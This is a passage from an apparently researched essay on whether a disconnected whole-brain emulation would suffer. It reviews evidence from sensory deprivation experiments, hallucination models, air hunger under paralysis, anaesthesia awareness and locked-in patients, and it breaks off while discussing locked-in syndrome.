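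The brainstem and hypothalamus also promote waking by releasing noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine and several other substances, but *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* concludes that none of them is necessary by itself. Mice that cannot make histamine, for example, are awake only slightly less than normal. Getting one of these substances wrong would therefore probably not put the emulation to sleep, but holding all of them at the low levels of deep sleep might, since slow waves normally appear when these signals weaken.

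Some errors would produce a mixture of sleep and waking. The drug atropine blocks one type of receptor for acetylcholine, another of these substances. Volunteers who took moderate doses had slowed EEGs, low mood and difficulty with complex tasks, but were awake and able to hold a conversation. An emulated person with too little acetylcholine activity could therefore be awake but look asleep on the simulated EEG. This is a problem for any measure of consciousness based on slow waves. People with the usual form of narcolepsy lack a substance called hypocretin. They sleep a normal amount, but their sleep is broken and features of dreaming sleep intrude while they are awake. An emulation without working hypocretin might have the same symptoms.

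The blood values discussed earlier could also keep an emulation awake. Neurons in the upper pons help wake a sleeping animal when carbon dioxide builds up. If a programmer set the emulation's carbon dioxide level too high, these neurons might prevent it from sleeping.

People who live without clocks or daylight still sleep and wake on a cycle of roughly a day, so the emulated brain's own clock should keep running without any input. But if a programmer held adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy as it builds up, at the level of a well-rested morning, the emulation would lose some of the normal pressure to sleep and might stay awake much longer than a person could. Letting adenosine build up and clear would be a simple way to provide some relief.

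### What each state would mean for suffering

Dreamless sleep would be harmless while it lasted. Operators could not assume that it would last, given the cats that regained waking patterns weeks after a midbrain cut. An emulation with fixed connections might never recover in this way, and in this one respect a cruder model could be safer than a better one. (Operators might also produce such a state on purpose, by simulated sedation.)

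Seizure-like activity is a risk for any model whose excitation and inhibition are out of balance, with or without a body. In people, a seizure that spreads through both hemispheres normally causes loss of consciousness. A seizure confined to part of the temporal lobe may leave the person fully aware and can cause intense fear. A model that was clearly malfunctioning could therefore still be suffering.

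Dreaming would be harder for an operator to notice. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* describes experiments in which researchers gave healthy men an anaesthetic until they stopped responding, or let them fall asleep, then woke them and immediately asked what they had experienced. Most had been having some kind of experience while unresponsive. A disconnected emulation could also dream, and some of its dreams could be nightmares. The pons, part of the brainstem, generates the main features of rapid-eye-movement sleep, the stage best known for vivid dreams, so an emulation that included the brainstem would have the machinery for that stage.

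The risk of distress is greatest if the emulated person is awake, because they could notice that their body and the world were missing, remember having had them, and expect the situation to continue. They might also hallucinate, but would not necessarily mistake the hallucinations for a real world. Zernicki's cats stayed awake throughout the first day after the cut. If emulations behaved the same way, the person would be awake for the whole of a test run lasting a few hours of subjective time, with no sleep to interrupt the experience.

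## How perception and thought change when input stops

In the 1950s, psychologists began paying healthy people to lie still for days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch. These experiments are the best available guide to how an adult brain responds when its input loses all pattern, but they are an imperfect guide to an emulation because the volunteers still had breathing bodies, ate regular meals and could leave when they wanted.

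### The McGill experiments

Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University published the first of these experiments in 1954. Their volunteers lay on a bed in a small, lit room, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. They heard little except the hum of a fan. Many began to see things that weren't there.

Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, extended the work with 13 male students, who agreed to stay for three to six days. Nine hallucinated during the main part of their stay, beginning after 30.6 hours on average, though one began after half an hour and another after 55 hours. A tenth, whom Doane had kept in darkness, hallucinated when light was let in near the end. Doane also reviewed the records of 29 earlier McGill volunteers. Four were confident that they had not hallucinated, and seven could not say when the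 images began or whether they had been awake. The other 18 first hallucinated after 9 to 85 hours, with an average of 33.

The images usually started as patches of light, streaks or thin lines. Some students went on to see patterns like floral wallpaper, then animals or ships, and occasionally landscapes or groups of people. The images seemed to be in front of their eyes rather than imagined, and the students had little control over them. When Doane asked one student to see a bottle of beer, the student saw an empty bottle, upside down.

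All 13 students reported distorted vision when they took off the mask. Most said the room shimmered or drifted, usually for less than 20 minutes. Other laboratories could not reproduce this. Zubek, the psychologist who ran the isolation laboratory at the University of Manitoba, reports in his review *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972) that no major distortions occurred there even after 14 days. He could not satisfactorily explain the difference, but thought McGill's procedure and its volunteers' personalities and motivation might have combined in some unusual way.

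Later work supports the hallucinations better, although the volunteers' expectations may have contributed to them. In 2004 Merabet and colleagues blindfolded 13 healthy adults for five days but let them hear, talk and move about. Ten hallucinated, mostly after the first day. They saw anything from spots of light to faces and landscapes, and they knew the images were not real. Doane had earlier tested four students who wore the translucent mask but could walk around and listen to the radio. Two hallucinated, and for one the hallucinations began during a walk outdoors. An emulation with a working body simulator and a broken visual interface might therefore hallucinate.

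Much shorter stays can also produce strange experiences. In 2009 Mason and Brady chose 19 people who had scored very high or very low on a questionnaire about seeing things that aren't there, and put them in a dark, echo-free room for 15 minutes. Five reported seeing faces, and two sensed something evil in the room. The low scorers had some of these experiences too, but fewer. Zubek distrusted studies lasting less than a day because he doubted that a lack of input caused their effects. That doubt seems reasonable for a 15-minute stay in an unfamiliar dark room.

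### Darkness compared with diffuse light

The goggles and fan at McGill produced perceptual deprivation, in which light and sound continue but have no pattern. Sensory deprivation reduces stimulation as far as possible, usually with darkness and silence. A programmer could similarly send an emulation's sensory nerves either random noise or very little input, and might assume that noise would cause less distress.

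Samson (1966) concluded from the studies then available that strong unpatterned stimulation generally had more drastic effects than complete deprivation. The exceptions were extreme procedures such as immersing people in water, which also reduces touch. As an explanation, Samson suggested that the sense organs might fire more on their own in darkness, or that people might be more used to darkness. The first suggestion is doubtful, at least for the eye, because Milosavljevic and colleagues found that the optic nerve's baseline firing rate rises with ambient light.

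Doane made the most direct comparison, by switching people between darkness and a translucent mask. He kept two of his 13 students in total darkness, under opaque masks, until near the end of their stay. One began hallucinating in the dark after an hour and a half, and both hallucinated almost immediately when he replaced the opaque masks with translucent ones. Doane also put five students who were already hallucinating into darkness. Their images became more vivid for a few minutes, then disappeared within two hours in three students and greatly weakened in the other two.

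Two other laboratories used different measures. In a 1962 study by HumRRO, a research office working for the US Army, nine of its staff spent up to four days in dark rooms, with a steady noise to mask outside sounds. For *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, Harper (1973) confined three groups of 12 students at Manitoba for a week, one in darkness, one in diffuse light and one with normal vision. Harper measured the fastest flicker they could detect before a light appeared steady, and reviewed earlier experiments in which only one eye was covered.

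| Measure | Darkness | Diffuse light |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 1 of 2 students (Doane); 10 of 13 blindfolded adults (Merabet); flashes of light only (HumRRO) | 8 of 11 isolated students and 2 of 4 who could move around (Doane) |
| Distorted vision afterwards | No major distortions at Manitoba after a week (Zubek) | Common at McGill; no major distortions at Manitoba after up to 14 days (Zubek) |
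| Thinking and learning | No clear change over four days (HumRRO) | Worse problem-solving at McGill (Doane) |
| Flicker detection, both eyes deprived | No difference from students with normal vision (Harper) | No difference from students with normal vision (Harper) |
| Flicker detection in the open eye, other eye covered | Worse at 3 and 6 hours, better by 24 hours (Harper) | No change over three days (Harper) |

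Diffuse light did more harm than darkness on some measures and at least as much on most of the others. The evidence on hallucinations is mixed, because Merabet's volunteers hallucinated in complete darkness about as often as McGill's did in diffuse light. The thinking tests are hard to compare, since HumRRO's staff already knew them. But none of these studies suggests that diffuse light protects people from hallucinations, and Doane's switching experiments suggest that it can trigger them.

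The flicker results are one point in favour of noise. Covering one eye with a black patch changed how well the other eye performed, but a translucent patch did not, so unpatterned stimulation can prevent at least one of the brain's responses to lost input. Harper mentions that a week without sight made people more sensitive to touch, sound, smell and taste. An emulation with a silent optic nerve might likewise become more sensitive to input from its other nerves, including noise.

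Because these experiments left the sensory nerves working, they cannot show whether noise would be better or worse than an input of zero.

### Two explanations of hallucination

People who lose much of their sight sometimes see detailed images of faces, animals or costumed figures. Their thinking remains normal, and they usually know that the images are not real. This condition is called Charles Bonnet syndrome, and researchers have used it to study why a brain with too little input produces images.

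One explanation for hallucinations during sensory deprivation is that neurons become more sensitive when their input falls. When the eyes send less, a neuron in the visual cortex fires below its usual average rate. Over hours or days, it compensates by strengthening all its incoming synapses together, or by changing the channels in its membrane so that it fires more easily. This normally keeps the brain stable. If the input never returns, the neuron may become so sensitive that stray activity sets it off. Neurons that used to fire together when the person saw a face may then fire together again, and the person sees a face that isn't there.

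In the other explanation, higher visual areas, which recognise whole objects, continually send predictions to lower areas, which handle details such as edges. The lower areas return an error signal wherever the prediction differs from the incoming signal, and the brain weights each error by how reliable the incoming signal seems. When the eyes send little that is reliable, the errors get little weight, so a wrong prediction goes uncorrected and the person sees what the higher areas predicted.

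In *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, Altieri and Battaglini (2026) combine the two explanations and argue that lost input is necessary for Charles Bonnet syndrome but not enough to cause it. Only about a fifth of people with significant visual impairment have the syndrome. Their hallucinations come and go, which a lasting rise in sensitivity would not explain. When researchers stimulated patients' visual cortex magnetically, the strength needed to make them see a flash of light varied unusually widely between patients, but was not consistently low. The prediction account better explains the organised content of the images, but Altieri and Battaglini acknowledge that few researchers have tested it directly in these patients. Neither explanation is well enough supported to predict which hallucinations an emulation would have.

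The same thing may happen to the sense of having a body. Doane's review of older medical work includes a compilation of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients felt a phantom of the missing part, usually straight away. Some could move the phantom at will, while others felt it stuck in one position. In a small study of children, none who lost a limb before age six developed a phantom, which suggests that phantoms depend on having learned what the body feels like. An emulation of an adult would have learned this, so it might feel a phantom body.

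### A simulated network that lost its input

In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (2013), Reichert, Seriès and Storkey tested the sensitivity explanation in a small artificial neural network. Its bottom layer held an image, and three layers above it represented what the image contained. They trained one version on 60,000 images of simple shapes and another on 60,000 handwritten digits. Signals could travel both up and down the layers, so the network could both recognise and generate digits.

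Each neuron was either on or off, with the probability

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b))

where s is the total input from connected neurons and b, the bias, sets how easily the neuron switches on. Reichert and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was on while the trained network viewed normal images, and used this as the neuron's target. Then they made the input permanently blank. After each round of 100 trials, they adjusted every neuron's bias by a simple rule:

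new b = old b + η × (target activity − current activity)

The constant η sets the speed of adjustment, and was 0.04 for the digit network. If a neuron used to be on 10% of the time and was now on 2%, the rule would raise its bias by 0.04 × 0.08, or 0.0032, in that round. The rule did not refer to digits, and the connections between neurons never changed.

To see what the network was representing, Reichert and colleagues used a second copy of it to turn the activity of the upper layers back into images. At first these images were as blank as the input, and activity fell in all three layers. The neurons grew more sensitive for some time before recognisable digits appeared, quite suddenly, and activity returned to normal more quickly. The digits came from the connections, which still held what the network had learned in training.

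Several variations resemble the settings that a programmer might choose for an emulation's nerves:

- **Random noise.** When a random 10% of the input pixels were white, the network needed less adjustment before it hallucinated than it did with blank input.
- **Frozen input.** When the input was always the same image, the network first represented it correctly and later represented objects that were not there.
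- **Partial loss.** When only the top half of the input was blank, the hallucinations stayed in the top half.

The noise result fits Doane's finding that diffuse light brought on hallucinations. Reichert and colleagues suggest that if neurons can raise their sensitivity only up to a limit, they may need some input, even noise, to produce images. This might explain why some patients stop hallucinating once they lose their sight completely, though long-term changes in the cortex might also be the reason.

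Modestly strengthening the signals travelling up from the input made the frozen-input network represent the real image again. By analogy, an emulation that had been hallucinating might not perceive restored input correctly at first, and might need help to do so.

A network trained only on digits is a very simplified visual cortex, and "hallucination" here means only that its activity matched something absent from its input. The experiment shows that the sensitivity explanation can work, but not that sensitivity is the main cause of hallucinations in people.

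### How soon an emulation might hallucinate

In online discussions about uploading, some people predict that an emulation without input would soon enter a dreamlike state, because deprived brains start to produce their own input within about half an hour. They offer this as reassurance, since a dream sounds better than nothingness.

HumRRO's staff slept through much of the first day or so, then spent much of their waking time in vivid, passive daydreams that were often hard to tell apart from sleeping dreams. Mason and Brady's volunteers reported odd experiences after only 15 minutes. But among the volunteers whose times Doane recorded, the earliest hallucination came after half an hour, and the averages were more than 30 hours. Three of Doane's 13 students and three of Merabet's 13 adults never hallucinated.

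The volunteers were also less cut off than an emulation might be, and nobody has tested how that difference would affect hallucinations. A disconnected emulation would lose every sense at once, which could make hallucinations more likely. But Doane's students hallucinated more when they were active or uncomfortable, and the emulation would have no bodily movement or discomfort unless someone simulated it. If the students' hallucinations depended partly on the body, an emulation might have fewer.

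A disconnected emulation could plausibly have dreamlike experiences, but there is no good reason to expect them within minutes or to count on them. The emulated person might still recognize their situation during these experiences, since Merabet's volunteers knew that what they saw was not real.

An operator might also miss the change, because an emulation running a thousand times faster than a living brain would go through 33 hours of subjective time in about two minutes.

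### What happens to thought

Bexton, Heron and Scott reported that isolation caused confusion and worse problem-solving, during the stay and just afterwards. Later results were less consistent. HumRRO tested its staff on reasoning, memory span, verbal fluency and learning at intervals of a day or two, and found no striking change compared with seven colleagues who had lived normally. It also cites work by Jack Vernon at Princeton University, in which people learned some material better after 48 hours in a dark, soundproof room. According to Harper's overview of the field, researchers found both improvements and impairments, and the same task could show either depending on when they gave it.

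HumRRO's staff did notice a change when they tried to think about problems of their own. Most had planned to work on a research problem or take stock of their lives, but they typically had little success. Several found it hard to keep the necessary facts in mind, and many found that even urgent matters came to seem unimportant. They mostly felt apathetic. Tests may not reveal this problem, because the experimenter provides the question, a reason to answer it and a break from the monotony. An emulation with nothing connected would have none of these.

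In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study by Zubek and MacNeill as evidence for mental deficits within days. The study was about immobilisation, so it is quite relevant to an emulation that cannot move but less relevant to a loss of sight or hearing. Harper reports that physical confinement alone could produce many of the effects first attributed to sensory deprivation, and that social isolation mattered relatively little. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not support a confident prediction that every emulation would show deficits within days.

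Sensory deprivation can affect older patients much more severely. Doane's review describes at least seven people over 60 who became delirious between the second and fourth nights after a surgeon bandaged their eyes for cataract surgery. All of them recovered. Another surgeon saw delirium in a patient who had only been kept in a dark room before the operation, so the surgery cannot explain every case. Many people who choose emulation may be old when they die, and a scan would copy the vulnerabilities of their ageing brains.

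No one has deprived volunteers of input for months. The closest cases are completely locked-in patients, who cannot move any muscle, even those of the eyes. In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer reviewed attempts to let 35 severely ill patients, most with motor neurone disease, communicate through recordings of their brain activity. None of the seven who were completely locked in could communicate even a reliable yes or no. Kübler and Birbaumer asked whether goal-directed thought might fade in such patients. Intentions normally lead to actions and results, and if they never do, the brain may gradually stop producing them, much as an animal stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

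The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only seven patients, who could have failed because of brain damage, drowsiness or poor equipment. In 2022 Birbaumer and other researchers reported that a completely locked-in man had used electrodes in his brain to spell out sentences, including requests about his food and care. At least one person in this state could still form and express goals. His case does not show what happens after years without any means of communication, because the researchers began working with him around the time he lost control of his eyes.

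Locked-in patients can usually still hear, and people talk to them and touch them. A disconnected emulation would have less contact with the world, so its goals might fade faster, if they fade at all. Losing them might be a relief, because a person who no longer planned for the future would have less to dread. But an operator who restored the connection might find that the person had stopped trying to respond.

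### An emulation with plasticity switched off

The current fly model has fixed connections, and early human emulations might too, but that alone would not necessarily prevent hallucinations. In Reichert's network, the connections were fixed throughout the blank-input experiment, and digits still appeared because each neuron could adjust its own sensitivity. If programmers also fixed the sensitivity, hallucinations of this kind should never begin.

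An emulation with plasticity switched off might still have hallucinations that start quickly. On the prediction account, the brain needs only the connections it already has to hallucinate, and an accurate scan would include those. People dream every night without days of adjustment, and most amputees feel a phantom limb immediately. Switching off plasticity would therefore be an unreliable way to prevent an emulation from hallucinating.

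Goal-directed thought should not fade as Kübler and Birbaumer suggested, because giving up on actions that never work is a form of learning. But the emulated person would also be unable to form lasting memories, so they could follow a thought only as long as ongoing brain activity kept it in mind. HumRRO's staff coped partly by working out what percentage of the four days had passed. An emulation without new memories could not keep count, and might be unable to tell three minutes from three weeks.

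If the operators later connected the emulation to a body, it might adjust quickly, because its neurons would be exactly as sensitive as they were at the start.

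## Where the distress would come from

Hallucinations and poor concentration are not always distressing. HumRRO's staff mostly felt apathetic, and the blindfolded adults in Merabet's study knew that the faces they saw were not real. People suffer far more when they cannot get enough air, or when they wake unable to move and do not know why. An emulation with nothing connected to it could face both at once, along with boredom, loneliness and the fear that nobody is coming. Some of these sources of distress depend on values that a programmer chooses, while others would come with the scanned brain.

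### Air hunger

The body's cells continually produce carbon dioxide, and the lungs remove it. If someone holds their breath, the gas builds up in the blood and makes the fluid around the brainstem more acidic. Brainstem neurons called central chemoreceptors respond by driving the breathing muscles harder, and the person feels a growing urge to breathe, known as air hunger. *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology* also lists low oxygen, exercise and acidic blood as causes of air hunger. Expanding the lungs relieves the feeling, even if a machine does it.

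Sensors in the neck arteries also detect carbon dioxide, but the brain can control its level without them. *Evaluating the Importance of the Carotid Chemoreceptors in Controlling Breathing during Exercise* reviews studies of patients who had lost these sensors. The patients kept their carbon dioxide close to its usual level during exercise, although air with too little oxygen no longer made them breathe harder. So the main sensors for this kind of air hunger are neurons inside the brain model, and they would keep working even if every nerve were disconnected.

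It is less certain how their activity becomes a feeling. One hypothesis is that the brainstem sends the forebrain a copy of its command to breathe. Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Acute partial paralysis alters perceptions of air, hunger, work and effort*. If the hypothesis is right, the brain model would contain the whole pathway.

Many physiologists had thought that breathlessness required the breathing muscles to contract, because fully paralysed people seemed to tolerate long pauses in breathing. *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) tested this on four healthy, unsedated volunteers. The researchers paralysed them completely with the drug vecuronium and set a ventilator to a fixed rate and depth. Then they secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas and collected a rating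 of air hunger every 45 seconds. The gas was rich in oxygen, so a lack of oxygen could not explain the results.

When the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath was around 35 mmHg, slightly below the normal level of about 40, the volunteers felt little or no air hunger. At around 44 mmHg, all four reported severe air hunger, which they said felt like holding their breath. They had given the same ratings at nearly the same levels before the drug.

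*Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (Gandevia, Killian and colleagues, 1993) reports much the same in three volunteers, who were also asked to "hold their breath" while paralysed. Their breathlessness became severe at an average carbon dioxide pressure of 42 mmHg when they held their breath and 46 mmHg when they rebreathed their own air. They could not hold their breath any longer when paralysed than when not.

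These drugs stop muscles from contracting but leave the sensory nerves of the chest working. A complete break of the spinal cord high in the neck also removes most sensation from the chest. When some of the same researchers raised carbon dioxide in ventilator-dependent people with such injuries, the patients felt air hunger too. So air hunger requires neither moving the chest nor feeling it. But the vagus nerve still carries signals from the lungs in these patients, as it did in the paralysed volunteers. An emulation might receive no signals from the lungs, so the effect of its carbon dioxide setting has to be inferred.

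| Carbon dioxide in the model | Closest human evidence | Likely effect with silent lung nerves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Probably no urge to breathe, but the simulated blood would be far too alkaline and neurons might misfire |
| 30 to 35 mmHg | Little or no air hunger on a ventilator | Probably little air hunger |
| About 40 mmHg (normal) | Comfortable with normal breathing, but severe breathlessness at 42 during a breath-hold | Possibly strong air hunger |
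| 44 mmHg or more | Severe air hunger even with the lungs moving | Severe air hunger that does not let up |
| No such variable | None | Depends on the firing rate built into the chemoreceptors |

The mistake in the third row is the easiest to make. A careful programmer would probably copy a healthy person's carbon dioxide level, but that level is comfortable only because healthy people are also breathing. Without signals from the lungs, the same level could feel like the later part of a breath-hold.

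The evidence for this is thin. Gandevia's breath-hold result comes from three people whose carbon dioxide was rising, and the rate of rise seems to affect the result. When the researchers added carbon dioxide during rebreathing, breathlessness became severe only at 52 mmHg. Lung transplants are also a reason for doubt, because the operation cuts the nerves from the lungs, yet recipients are not constantly breathless at rest, though they can still feel their chests move. Even so, a carbon dioxide level in the low thirties looks safer than a normal one and has no downside.

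A living person with air hunger can usually act to relieve it. In *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996), six healthy adults controlled their own ventilators to keep the feeling as weak as possible. An emulation's brainstem could command deeper breaths, but without lungs, the carbon dioxide level would stay at whatever value the programmer had set. High carbon dioxide can also cause panic, even in people with damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in most kinds of fear.

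### Being awake and unable to move

An emulation without a body simulator could not move, speak or open its eyes. The people who know most about this experience are volunteers who took paralysing drugs while awake, and patients who received them by accident or with too little anaesthetic.

In 1993, Topulos, Lansing and Banzett, who had all worked on the 1990 air hunger study, published an account of complete paralysis in awake people. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites it and two later papers as evidence that trying to move while completely paralyzed is distressing.

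The later papers concern ten anaesthesia providers whom Schuller and his team paralysed with two drugs in succession. A blood pressure cuff kept the drugs out of one arm, so the volunteers could answer questions with hand signals. *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024) describes their experiences. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an essay on these experiments, the first drug produced a profound heaviness, while the second felt no different from "lying comfortably at rest". Anxiety was still common, even though the volunteers used such drugs at work, had agreed to take them and could signal to the experimenters. One volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die".

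Some distress in paralysis experiments comes from throat problems or low oxygen. In a 1989 experiment described in the same essay, six partly paralysed volunteers became anxious when their airways began to close and they had trouble swallowing. Six people dropped out of another, recent partial-paralysis study because of panic or discomfort, but that study also tested their response to low oxygen. An emulation would not choke on saliva unless someone simulated the saliva.

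Patients who wake during surgery have had no such preparation. The largest collection of their reports comes from the United Kingdom's fifth National Audit Project. Its chapter *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, by Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo, reports that anaesthetists used these paralysing drugs in 46% of general anaesthetics, but that 97% of patients with certain or probable awareness had received them. Part of the reason is that an unparalysed patient who starts to wake can move, which prompts the anaesthetist to give more anaesthetic.

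More than twice as many patients reported paralysis without pain (59) as pain without paralysis (26). Of those who felt paralysed, 61% were distressed at the time, compared with 77% of those who also felt pain. Two-thirds of the episodes happened before or after the operation, so most of these patients were not feeling the surgery. Some had severe and lasting distress after episodes of only a few seconds.

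These percentages probably overstate how often paralysis is distressing. The audit relied on reported cases, and *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* notes that many patients do not mention the experience unless someone asks. Those who do may have had a worse time. But studies that followed a whole group of patients also link awareness during paralysis with distress. In a study of 11,785 patients that the audit chapter cites, 11 of the 14 who were aware while paralysed had pain, anxiety or later psychological symptoms. Four others were aware without paralysis, and none of them felt anxious or had later symptoms. The University of Maryland School of Medicine summarises a study of 388 emergency patients who received paralysing drugs. The 13 who had been aware rated the threat about twice as high as the rest did.

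The worst later effects followed drug mix-ups in which patients were paralysed before receiving any anaesthetic. Psychological symptoms after awareness can last for years. Pandit writes in his 2025 article that such trauma occurs only in patients who received paralysing drugs. This slightly overstates the audit's findings, since one of its few unparalysed patients had a severe outcome, but the association is still strong. A few seconds of subjective time could be enough to harm an emulated person who remembered them, even if the operators connected the body simulator straight afterwards.

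### Understanding what has happened

Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo suspect that paralysis distressed patients because it was entirely new to them and they could not explain it. One patient felt both paralysis and pain during an operation but did not worry much about the paralysis, because they already knew that surgical patients are supposed to be paralysed. Another received a paralysing drug too early and thought they were dying of a stroke. The anaesthetist immediately said they knew what was happening and could fix it. The patient had flashbacks for two or three days but few lasting effects.

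These are single cases, and many of Schuller's volunteers were anxious even though they understood exactly what was happening. Understanding seems to help some people a great deal without making paralysis safe. An emulation's operators could explain the situation to the person before the scan, if they did so early enough for the brain to store the memory. They could offer reassurance during the run only if they had connected at least one sense.

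### Why paralysis might be frightening in itself

Pandit offers an explanation that could affect how a programmer sets the nerves from the limbs. When the brain sends a command to move, it also keeps a record of the command, called an efference copy, and compares it with the sensations that the movement produces. If they match, the cortex can ignore the movement, which is why people hardly notice most of their own movements. If they don't match, the cortex becomes more alert and sends further commands.

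A paralysing drug blocks the muscles but not the sensory nerves. When the brain commands an arm to move, the nerves from the arm signal that it is still. Stronger commands produce the same signal, and on Pandit's account the growing mismatch arouses and frightens the patient. A spinal anaesthetic blocks signals in both directions, so the brain has no sensation to compare with the command, and patients are usually calm and slightly sleepy.

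If Pandit is right, an emulation with silent limb nerves might be calmer than one whose limb nerves kept signalling a body at rest, even though resting signals otherwise look like the more natural choice. But patients with a spinal anaesthetic can also talk, move their arms and see the room, and they expect their legs to go numb. Pandit acknowledges that critics could call his theory a convenient explanation after the fact, since nobody used it to predict any of these observations. The theory is little more than a reason to test both settings cautiously if anyone ever has to choose.

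The brain can also produce a sense of movement without any feedback. Gandevia and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex of paralysed volunteers with a magnetic pulse, and the volunteers felt their wrists and fingers twitch. The same thing happened in separate experiments when the forearm and hand were numb as well as paralysed. An emulated person might therefore sometimes feel that a limb had moved, which could comfort them or add to their confusion.

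Having some control may greatly reduce distress. Pandit describes a patient whom the anaesthetist Tunstall kept largely awake during surgery in the 1970s, paralysed except for one forearm. Tunstall talked to her throughout, and she answered by moving her hand. Pandit presumes that being able to move and hearing a reassuring voice prevented any trauma. Because she had both, her case cannot show which one mattered.

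### The panic button experiment

Isolated volunteers also had reason to expect a bad experience. Many experimenters screened them for psychiatric problems, asked them to sign frightening legal forms and gave them a button to press if they could not bear the isolation. Orne and Scheibe (1964) asked whether these precautions might produce some of the symptoms on their own.

Twenty male college students took part and were paid two dollars an hour. Ten met an experimenter in a white coat, who took their medical history beside a tray of drugs marked "Emergency Tray". They signed a form releasing the hospital from liability, and the experimenter showed them a red button labelled "Emergency Alarm" and told them not to hesitate to use it. The other ten met an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them they were a comparison group for a sensory deprivation study. They had no tray, form or alarm,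 and could get out by knocking on a window. The instructions asked both groups to report any hallucinations or disorientation, and neither group knew how long the session would last.

The experimenter then left each student alone in the same room for four hours, unless the student asked to leave sooner. The room was well lit and had two comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and a pile of optional sums. The students could walk about and could hear footsteps, cars and birds, so there was no sensory deprivation.

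The students with the alarm did worse on 13 of 14 measures taken from earlier deprivation studies. Only six differences were statistically significant, and by a lenient standard, but the overall pattern was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Students in the experiment saw the walls waver, objects on the desk come to life or coloured spots appear. Some could not think about anything serious for more than a few seconds. Others feared that the experimenter had forgotten them, or that the building would burn down with them inside. These symptoms were significantly more common in the group with the alarm. Orne and Scheibe thought these students looked as if they were "almost being tortured" next to the relaxed comparison group. That impression is weaker evidence than the tests, because the experimenter knew which group each student was in.

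One student pressed the alarm and left. A student in the comparison group also became upset and knocked on the window three minutes before the four hours ended.

The experiment cannot show how much the button contributed, because the coat, the tray, the form and the button were all used together. Orne and Scheibe also stress that they learned nothing about the effects of real deprivation, which might cause the same symptoms by itself. But they thought the students' discomfort was real. Expectation may therefore cause distress, as well as being a source of error in the older studies. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) points out that the 15-minute isolation study described earlier has this weakness too, because it used a panic button.

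An emulated person would arrive with expectations. They would probably remember agreeing to the procedure, and perhaps a long conversation about what could go wrong. Finding only darkness, they might conclude that the emulation had failed, that they had died or that the company had gone bankrupt. Students in Orne and Scheibe's 1964 study developed similar fears in a comfortable room with food. A real stop button would give an emulation some control, and both groups in the study could leave, so the results are not a reason to deny an emulation a way out.

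### Boredom, loneliness and no end in sight

Isolation is often unpleasant even when nothing frightening happens. *Sensory Deprivation*, an early review in the American Journal of Psychiatry, found that isolated people commonly craved stimulation and bodily movement, and felt oppressed and depressed. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and Smith's fuller report on HumRRO's four-day study, concluded that the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides isolation.

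A disconnected emulation would have the brain circuits behind these desires but no means of satisfying them. An emulation that could not form new memories would not remember how long it had gone without stimulation, so prolonged boredom might be impossible for it. But it could still be frightened. It could never get used to its situation, and might rediscover every few minutes that its body was missing.

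Loneliness is harder to predict. Harper judged that social isolation mattered relatively little in the deprivation experiments, but those lasted only days, and the volunteers knew that experimenters were watching them and that they would soon go home. The emulated person might not know either of these things. Orne and Scheibe's students were also under observation, yet in less than four hours some worried that everyone had forgotten them.

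Not knowing when the deprivation will end could make all of this worse. If an emulation runs faster than a living brain, its operators may not realise how long they have left someone alone. An emulation running a thousand times faster and left on for an eight-hour night would go through about eleven months, far longer than any experiment has lasted.

### People who float and feel fine

Many people pay to spend about an hour in a flotation tank, and they often come out relaxed. Researchers call this flotation-REST (restricted environmental stimulation therapy). Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, revisited Orne and Scheibe's question because people had come to regard REST as beneficial, whereas the publicity in 1964 had been about stress. That change in reputation alone could change how people felt during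 a session.

Researchers have since tried flotation with people who might be expected to cope badly. *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (Garland, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people with anxiety and depression could use the tank safely. That question is more relevant here than whether floating is an effective treatment for anxiety, which a trial of this kind cannot establish.

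Losing the sense of one's body can also be pleasant. *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST* (2024) compared an hour in a floatation tank with an hour on a warm waterbed, and linked altered states during floating to a feeling that the body's boundaries were dissolving and to a distorted sense of time. In *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST* (2026), people described profound positive emotions, and a few described an envelope of light around the body. An isolated volunteer at McGill might have reported similar experiences as symptoms.

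Neither group of participants was typical. In the waterbed comparison, 70% practised meditation or something like it at least monthly, and so did all seven people who saw light in the interview study. People who enjoy floating are also more likely to sign up for a study of it. More importantly, floaters choose to float, know the session will last about an hour and can get out. They can breathe, move and feel their hearts beating. These studies are good evidence that darkness, silence and a fading sense of the body don't have to cause distress, but they don't show what happens when someone cannot move, breathe or leave.

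### Locked-in patients who say they are happy

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. Most people who have it can still move their eyes up and down but little else, while the completely locked-in patients described earlier cannot do even that. Healthy people tend to think the condition would be unbearable. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 36% of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and another 39% were unsure.

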